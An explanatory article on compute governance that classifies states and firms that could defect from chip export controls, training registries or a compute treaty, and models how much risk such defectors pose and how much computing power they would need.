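# Compute Governance When a Few Defectors Can Undermine It

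## What is compute governance, and who could defect from it?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing power that AI models need. "Compute" refers both to this computing power and to the specialised chips that supply it. Governments already require licences to export AI chips, and they place duties on developers whose training runs (the long calculations that turn data into a working model) exceed a set size. Researchers have proposed going further, with an international agreement to limit large training runs and admit inspectors.

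All of this depends on participation. An export licence requirement stops a buyer only if no other seller steps in and no middleman resells the goods. A limit on training runs slows AI down only if the developers who matter observe it. An actor whose conduct defeats a regime's purpose is called a defector. The term doesn't imply guilt, because a country that never signed an agreement breaks no promise by ignoring it.

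### Why chips give governments a handle

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the field's founding survey. It starts by contrasting chips with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy and share at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that can be in only one data centre at a time.

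Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. In mid-2026, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, was the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch put its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts and its capital costs at about $35 billion. Chips are also excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply them, and quantifiable, because anyone with access to them can count them and look up their speed. Very few firms can make them. Sastry and colleagues argued that a government could use these properties to see who is building what, influence who gets chips and enforce rules on those who have them.

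The same survey listed reasons for caution, most of which relate to defection. Better algorithms and hardware reduce what a developer must spend to reach a given capability. Some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. Controls also give people a motive to smuggle chips or to build a supply chain that the controls do not cover.

For now there is essentially one supply chain for the best chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes its bottlenecks. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips. All but Huawei send their designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC also does the final packaging, joining the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is very fast and is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and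 Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC and the memory makers need to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

A handful of governments can therefore close most routes to a leading-edge chip if they act together, but it is less certain how long that will remain true. Huawei already has its chips made through a separate supply chain, which supplied roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty technical safeguards in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and warned that chipmaking may become less concentrated in about the time engineers would need to develop the safeguards a treaty would most rely on.

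### How people measure compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal part. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a slow cluster can complete a very large run given enough time.

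Chips vary a good deal in speed, so a bare count of them can mislead. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out the method:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Both speeds refer to arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that large AI laboratories now widely use. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses the chips' rated speeds, but real performance in a large cluster also depends on how quickly the chips exchange data and how well the software coordinates them. Two stocks of equal size in H100-equivalents may therefore train the same model at different speeds.

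A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, obtain a licence for it or stop it. The best-known example is the one in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4's training took fifty times that much. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the leading ones.

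### Two tools in use and one on paper

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States began with chipmaking equipment and particular Chinese companies, then extended its controls to advanced AI chips in general in October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, added Nvidia's H20 (a chip for the Chinese market) in April 2025 and partly relaxed the rules later that year. It and several allies also control exports of items earlier in the supply chain that few companies make, including EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory.

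Ansari pointed out that such controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale and can notice when a shipment to one country continues to another. They also assume that a buyer who cannot import chips cannot get the same computing power remotely, by using chips in another country's data centre over a network. The controls themselves provide no way to make these checks or to prevent remote access. Leakage is controlled compute that reaches, by any route, those the regime is meant to keep it from.

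The second tool is the training registry, an official record of large training runs or the models they produce, which developers fill in themselves. The EU's threshold works in a similar way, as did US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud companies with very large clusters. Sastry and colleagues had considered it a strength of compute that people can easily measure, report and verify it. Two years later, Ansari concluded from the rules that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Both can be true, because an inspector in a data centre can count the chips, but only if someone lets the inspector in, and the count does not show what the chips have been computing.

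The third tool centers on verification, the means by which parties check that others keep the rules. No international compute agreement exists yet. Most proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari judged that some of the cruder methods are ready now, including checking cloud companies' billing records and measuring a site's electricity use. Tamper-resistant meters inside chips are not ready; estimates that Ansari cited allow 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips carry them.

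### Who holds the world's compute

Whether a defector matters depends partly on how much compute it has, and the figures for that are estimates. Epoch AI compiles them from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, and most of its 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of some 20 million. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of that stock, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise China's share to 8 or 9%.

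These totals go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing of newer work, gives a slower rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 for the compute sold each quarter. Simple extrapolation at those two rates would put the world stock between 50 and 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the world stock nine months earlier.

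Counting chips by owner is only one way to compare countries' compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, hardly appear. The Chinese totals also exclude capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chips can instead be counted by destination. Customs and production records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, suggest that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives the United States an advantage of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at nine to one, and the ownership figures, which compare five American companies with all Chinese ones, give about fourteen to one. All three ratios are large, but they differ enough that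 anyone whose argument depends on a particular one should explain why.

There is surprisingly little AI computing power outside these two countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reported that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI clusters in operation, and that all of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to hold less computing power than New Carlisle. This makes a regime simpler to start, because very few governments have to agree, but that may change. In the paper's financial model, how quickly a data centre can get power and start operating matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks, and the United Arab Emirates ranks beside the United States at the top. A country with little compute today could host a good deal of it within a few years if it approves projects quickly.

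### Four kinds of defector

An **outsider** is a state that never joined the regime, or a developer in such a state. China is outside the US-led chip controls because it is their target, and Huawei shows what an outsider can still produce. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Its flagship chip that year is about half as fast as an H100, so its total output is perhaps 750,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much, but Huawei's output for the year still slightly exceeds the entire capacity of New Carlisle. It is unclear without further argument whether to worry about Huawei's share of production or its absolute output.

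Outsiders threaten export controls most directly, since refusing to sell matters less once the buyer has another supplier. They would also weaken any international agreement they declined to sign. The controls still constrain Huawei, whose manufacturing partner cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory.

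A **cheat** is a member state that secretly breaks the rules it has accepted. No international compute agreement is in force, so there are no real cases yet, but a government could sign a limit on training runs, open its declared data centres to inspectors, and train a model that exceeds the limit at an undeclared site. Cheating threatens agreements that rely on inspections, and the damage could begin before anyone cheats, because a state that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to restrain itself.

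An **evader** is a firm or person that breaks the rules of a state that itself applies them. Of the four kinds of defector, evaders have left the most evidence. Smugglers have repeatedly evaded the American controls and diverted hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Trade statistics suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports for the same trade, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, which is all Juniewicz claimed, but does not prove it, since two customs services can record the same goods differently.

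Evaders mainly threaten export controls, but a developer that leaves a large training run out of its reports would also threaten a training registry. The local police and customs service are at least nominally on the regime's side against an evader but work for the defector when it is a cheat, and this difference affects the remedy. Different kinds of defectors can also work together, as when a smuggler in a country that applies the controls supplies a developer in one that does not.

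A **quitter** is a member that openly withdraws. The closest real example is the United States, which revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, about fifteen months after issuing it, ending the reporting duties it had placed on its own developers. The parallel is imperfect because no treaty required the United States to keep those duties, but it shows how vulnerable a training registry is to a change of government, especially in the country where most large training runs take place. An international agreement would face the same danger. It would also have to deal with the fact that AI chips last for several years, so a state that bought them as a member in good standing would still have them when it left.

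## When can one defector undo everyone else's restraint?

A defector with a given stock of chips may cause only minor problems for one regime but make another fail. This depends on what the regime is meant to achieve and how the actions of separate actors combine into a shared outcome.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In economics, a public good is a benefit that everyone can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI and describes the free-rider problem, in which a state or company can enjoy the safety that others provide and so may contribute too little itself.

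How much free riding harms a group depends on how its members' contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules. Under the sum rule, the group gets the total of its members' contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it gets only the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it gets the largest. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives international examples. Slowing climate change follows the sum rule, and Monaco's emissions make no real difference. Eradicating polio follows the weakest-link rule, because every country has to take part. Diverting an asteroid follows the best-shot rule, because one country with the right missile can do it for everybody.

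Compute governance has at least three purposes, and they do not all follow the same rule.

Keeping a lead over a rival comes close to the sum rule. Counting smuggled chips as China's, at Epoch AI's median estimate, cuts the American lead in chip ownership from about 14:1 to about 8:1. If enforcement had halved the smuggling, the lead would have been about 10:1, so even imperfect controls can preserve some of the lead.

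The effect on capability may be smaller than the effect on chip counts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between a leading country and a follower, assuming that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's position.

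The second purpose is to let governments see risky training, and each addition helps here too. A government that knows about eight out of ten large training runs can prepare for what those eight produce. This 80% coverage is misleading only if the two missing runs are unusually dangerous, because the other eight may then carry much less than 80% of the risk.

Preventing anyone from building a dangerous system is harder, and it follows the weakest-link rule. Building such a system is a best-shot effort, in which the most successful project determines the outcome for everyone. Collective restraint is therefore only as strong as the restraint of the least cautious developer able to build one. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It argues that a single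 incautious project outside the agreement could nullify the caution of every member. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few powerful states may supply some public goods alone if they gain enough from it. Such states could pay for the world's safety research, but they cannot exercise restraint on another state's behalf.

Hirshleifer found that free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the total, so anyone who shirks loses too. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. This incentive is less reassuring for AI, because it works only on developers who agree there is a danger. A developer who believes its system is safe, or who thinks the prize is worth the risk, does not expect to lose by going ahead.

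### How risk adds up across actors

In its pure form the weakest-link rule treats every defector as certain to cause a disaster. It is more realistic to give each one a probability. Let *p* be the chance that one unrestrained actor causes a catastrophe within a year, and *n* the number of such actors. Each gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If their risks are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives:

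chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *p*, so the values below only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Unrestrained actors | Yearly risk from each | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |

On these assumptions, restraint by ninety actors out of a hundred removes most of the risk even though ten carry on. When the individual risks are small and the actors few, the total risk is almost exactly *n* × *p*, the number of actors times the risk each one runs, so each actor that holds back lowers the total by about *p*. A lone defector undoes everyone else's restraint only if its own risk is high. But risk also accumulates over time, and ten actors who each run a 1% risk every year for ten years bring the total back to 63%.

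The last row of the table accounts for the fact that those who stay out are probably more reckless than those who join. MIRI itself warns that under partial adoption, the responsible actors slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. Ten holdouts at 5% each produce a yearly risk of 40%, four times what ten average actors would produce. But if those ten had been equally reckless before the agreement, the yearly risk from all hundred would have been 76%, so the other ninety have still removed nearly half of it by joining.

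Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in a shared method could affect all of them at once. Suppose, in the extreme case, that every developer uses the same method, and that each year it has a 1% chance of failing disastrously for everyone who uses it. The total risk is then 1% a year whether a hundred developers use it or only one. Shared flaws thus make many developers less dangerous together than the formula predicts, but they also remove the benefit of partial restraint, since the last remaining developer still carries the whole risk.

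Assuming a fixed *p* is no safer. Gan uses a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in the coming month if none has happened yet; a steady 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. In the model, the hazard rises as systems become more capable and as progress speeds up, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts it to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Three quarters of the total hazard in an 18-month sprint falls in the last three months. If that is roughly right, a regime that stops a defector late, but before the end, still avoids most of the danger.

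The risk also depends heavily on what the second country does after the first has finished. If the first to finish can end the danger from the other, Gan's model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe when both countries race and 7% when they pause together for two years. If it can't, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the slower country still completes its own dangerous run. These percentages depend on inputs that Gan took from a scenario, but the gap between 7% and 79% explains why people who agree about the value of a pause can disagree completely about whether one remaining developer would spoil it.

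### When well-meaning actors disagree

A defector need not be reckless or selfish. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but his decision was enough to bring rabbits to the whole country. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem.

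In their model, each of *N* agents could take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit the world. Nobody knows the action's true value, *V*, so each agent estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the formula for independent risks again, with errors of judgement in place of accidents.

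Suppose several agents independently estimate the value of an action whose true value is −1, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent has only a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial, but the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even though the agents' judgements are unbiased on average, because the most optimistic agent decides for all.

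In the model, everyone means well and errors are independent. AI developers read the same research, which makes their errors more alike and lowers the chance that one of them proceeds by mistake. The model also leaves out their commercial and military reasons to proceed, which raise that chance.

Agents can reduce the curse by pooling what they know, by voting, or by discounting their own optimism. In one worked case, each of four agents should hold back unless it estimates the action's value at more than 1, although a lone agent could justifiably act on any positive estimate. Deferring to national law does not solve the problem for a technology with worldwide effects, because the country with the most favourable view will permit what the others forbid. Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that mavericks have often been right, but reply that people may remember the successes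 better than the failures, and that past societies may have had too little independent action for other reasons.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any single actor can block an initiative. If a compute treaty took effect only after every state had ratified it, the least convinced government could block it for all the others. Requiring unanimity therefore creates a second way for one actor to defeat the regime, even though it seems like the natural answer to a weakest-link problem.

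### How defectors change the behaviour of others

In a race, unlike in the cases discussed so far, one competitor's conduct changes the risks that the others are willing to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of how this happens.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

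Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a sliver of safety raises its chance of winning by that sliver divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it has a 1/*n* chance of being the winner and bearing the extra risk. Each team cuts safety until gain and loss balance, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore:

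risk = 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*

With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. An extra competitor therefore raises the total by more than its own risk, because it leads every other team to take less care.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the model's formula gives a risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Sharing information can raise the risk. In the two-team case with *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know each other's capabilities. Inspectors who reveal how close a rival is could therefore do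 harm if the race continues.

In the model, teams cannot stop, and at full enmity a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. Two states choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe for the winner. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for the case where the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. If both states consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, they race. If they consider it more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each prefers to pause only if the other does too.

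Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a stable pause harder to reach. Their model also leaves out domestic politics and assumes that the race ends as soon as one state succeeds.

### How one exit can empty an agreement

When each member's restraint depends on that of the others, small differences between members can decide whether an agreement survives. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they join in. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, and the riot would end after one broken window.

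The same reasoning applies to a compute agreement with ten members. One leaves regardless of what the rest do. Of the other nine, one would leave after one departure, another after two, and so on up to nine. The first exit prompts the second, the second prompts the third, and so on until all ten have left. But if the member who would have left after one departure waits for two instead, nobody follows the defector and nine members remain. This change raises the average threshold of those nine only from 5 to 5.1, so an observer who knew just the average could not have told which agreement would hold.

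*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a complete collapse. At every number of departures *L*, from zero to one short of the full membership, more than *L* members must have a threshold of *L* or less. Departures stop at the first *L* where this condition fails, so an earlier failure leaves more members in the agreement. If the member who would have left after five departures waited for six, the agreement would still lose five of its ten members.

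Relying on such a gap would be unwise. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people occasionally act against their thresholds, a little randomness made the outcome depend less on gaps and could even start a cascade without an instigator. These effects grew with group size, so they may be weaker among ten governments than in a crowd. More seriously, nobody knows the governments' thresholds, which depend on what each would gain by staying. The model also counts all departures equally, but the other members would be far more alarmed if the United States left than if a state without data centres did.

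MIRI describes how an agreement might begin to unravel. One state rushes to build superintelligence, and other states, unsure that anyone can stop it, abandon the agreement and join the race. Reluctance to join the agreement could spread in a similar way, as firms in prospective member states lobby against rules that don't bind their foreign competitors.

### Counting usable compute instead of countries

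MIRI argues that partial membership can work if the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. On this view, the "near-universal" participation that these arguments seem to demand should be measured by the share of usable compute under the agreement. In the risk formula, *n* should then count only the actors with enough compute to build something dangerous, which would exclude most states.

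The reply is partly persuasive. An agreement signed by every country except China would have almost universal membership but leave out the second-largest AI power. An agreement between only the United States and China would cover about 82% of the compute produced since 2022. Leaving out a country with no large cluster makes little immediate difference to the risk, although MIRI notes that members would still have to spend resources monitoring that country, and that it could host research a cheating member wants to hide.

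The word "usable" matters because a count by location puts a data centre inside the agreement even if an outsider rents its chips over a network, or if its own government secretly uses it for forbidden training. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), identifies countries outside the agreement and covert projects by member states as separate threats. A sound measure would add together the compute that outsiders own, the compute they can reach remotely and the compute that members conceal. Ordinary ownership statistics include only the first.

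Compute is also an incomplete measure of what a defector can do. Researchers can move to a country outside the agreement, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system requires. MIRI accepts that such progress could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it thinks this would take a state with little compute many years.

The most serious weakness is measuring coverage as a percentage. A percentage is the right measure for keeping a lead, which depends on how much compute a rival has relative to one's own. But preventing a dangerous system from being built anywhere depends on whether any one defector has enough compute to build it, which is an absolute amount. The 18% of compute that an American and Chinese agreement would miss came to roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even an agreement that covered 99% of the world's stock would have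 left out about 200,000. At recent growth rates, the same 1% would be between 500,000 and 660,000 by the end of 2026.

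## How much computing power does a defector need?

The 200,000 H100-equivalents left outside a 99% agreement are a dangerous amount if they can deliver enough FLOP to train a dangerous model. Their output can be calculated, but the number of FLOP needed to train such a model is uncertain and falls every year.

### From chips to training runs

A cluster's output is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

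*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs achieve only part of this. Assuming 40% of the peak, and rounding the peak to 10¹⁵, one H100 delivers about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

| H100s | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
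|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

On these figures, the 200,000 H100-equivalents could have repeated the training of Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about ten weeks.

The 40% figure could be too high or too low. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 70 to 75% of their peak on matrix multiplication, the core operation of training, but a whole training run will reach a lower percentage. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumed 30% for one of the largest data centres. At that rate, the 290-day run would take about 385 days. Using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, would shorten the run.

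More importantly, the table counts only the final training run and leaves out experiments. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy what the leaders have shown to work, use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. The table is therefore roughly right for a defector that repeats a known recipe, but it understates the compute needed by one that has to develop its own.

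### One site or many

The chips can be spread across several buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several large clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors pools its computers.

Distributed training mainly suits the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

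In its 2025 review, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs, which are spread over the internet, had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because it thinks that collecting enough chips will be harder than overcoming the technical obstacles, which it considers manageable. From the size of past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network, it estimated that today's decentralised training networks could grow between 30- and 3,000-fold. Spreading the work also reduces performance. In one set of experiments, going from one participant to eight was equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation implies that a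 run with 10,000 participants would need six times as many FLOP for the same result.

Those limits protect a high threshold better than a low one. The largest active network that Epoch AI found had about a three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data centre. Running continuously, it would still take only about two weeks to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any training run. Kryś and colleagues add that dispersed training is harder to detect and shut down, and that developers could divide their compute to stay under a threshold. They still think export controls remain relevant, since spreading chips out does not increase their number.

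### Why the requirement keeps falling

Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although data may account for much of it. Ho and colleagues (2024), the standard source for estimates, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. They studied pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

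At that rate, a task that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Finishing it in 290 days takes 10,000 H100s today, but would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four.

A falling requirement also means the longest times in the table overstate how long a defector would be delayed. A developer with 100 H100s would need eight years for a 10²⁵ task if it started now. If it waited two years for better methods, it could finish in another 11 months.

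With faster chips, a defector needs the same number of FLOP but fewer chips, and so a smaller building. Blablová and Rahman list peak speeds of 125 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's V100 (2017), 312 trillion for the A100 (2020), 989 trillion for the H100 (2022) and 2,250 trillion for the B200 (2024). About 490 B200s could thus replace the 1,100 H100s above. A defector that cannot buy the newest chips misses this gain, and if it uses Huawei's chips instead, it also has to work with software that developers often describe as unstable and poorly documented.

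The third force is the growing number of ways to improve a model after pre-training. For example, developers can train it to reason step by step before it answers. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that this training improved the first reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks this advance, on some benchmarks, with the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

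A model that reasons uses more compute each time it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such methods improve a model after it is trained, whereas earlier gains came mostly from more training compute and larger datasets. A cap on training runs therefore doesn't cover some of the compute that now makes models more capable. A defector could train a model below the cap and then use its remaining chip time for longer answers.

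All this makes enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute needed for a violation falls, more actors can commit one, and that finding hidden facilities is the first enforcement task to become unworkable. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is already close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

### How fast it falls is in dispute

Threefold a year is well within the range of estimates, but that range is very wide. The *International AI Safety Report* gives two- to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, now gives a best guess of about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two- and 50-fold.

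MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It takes models released between 2023 and 2025, finds those that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and fits a line through them. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. MIRI forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold.

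Experiments give much lower figures. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined each year's published model recipe with each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period and better recipes by a factor of 3.7, but the combined reduction was only 1.57-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023.

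| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10²⁶ task to become a 10²⁵ task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments, public data and recipes | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistics on past models | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 1 year |
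| MIRI | Forecast for developers catching up | 20× | 9 months |

Differences in method partly explain why the estimates vary so much. Researchers who compare released models have few data points, since companies rarely publish their training compute. They may also mistake copying for efficiency. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs seems to need very little compute if the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. This is less of an error when estimating what a defector needs, because a defector may well be copying. The high estimates are therefore more relevant to a defector that can use the leaders' models, and the low ones to a defector that cannot.

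### Whether small developers share in the progress

Gundlach and colleagues also question whether a single yearly rate makes sense. They removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an earlier design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale.

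Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 puts total progress since 2012 at a factor of about 3,360. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of data accounted for 88% of that progress on a logarithmic scale. Big developers gained far more from the same discoveries than small ones did. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over a similar period may have been as little as 20-fold.

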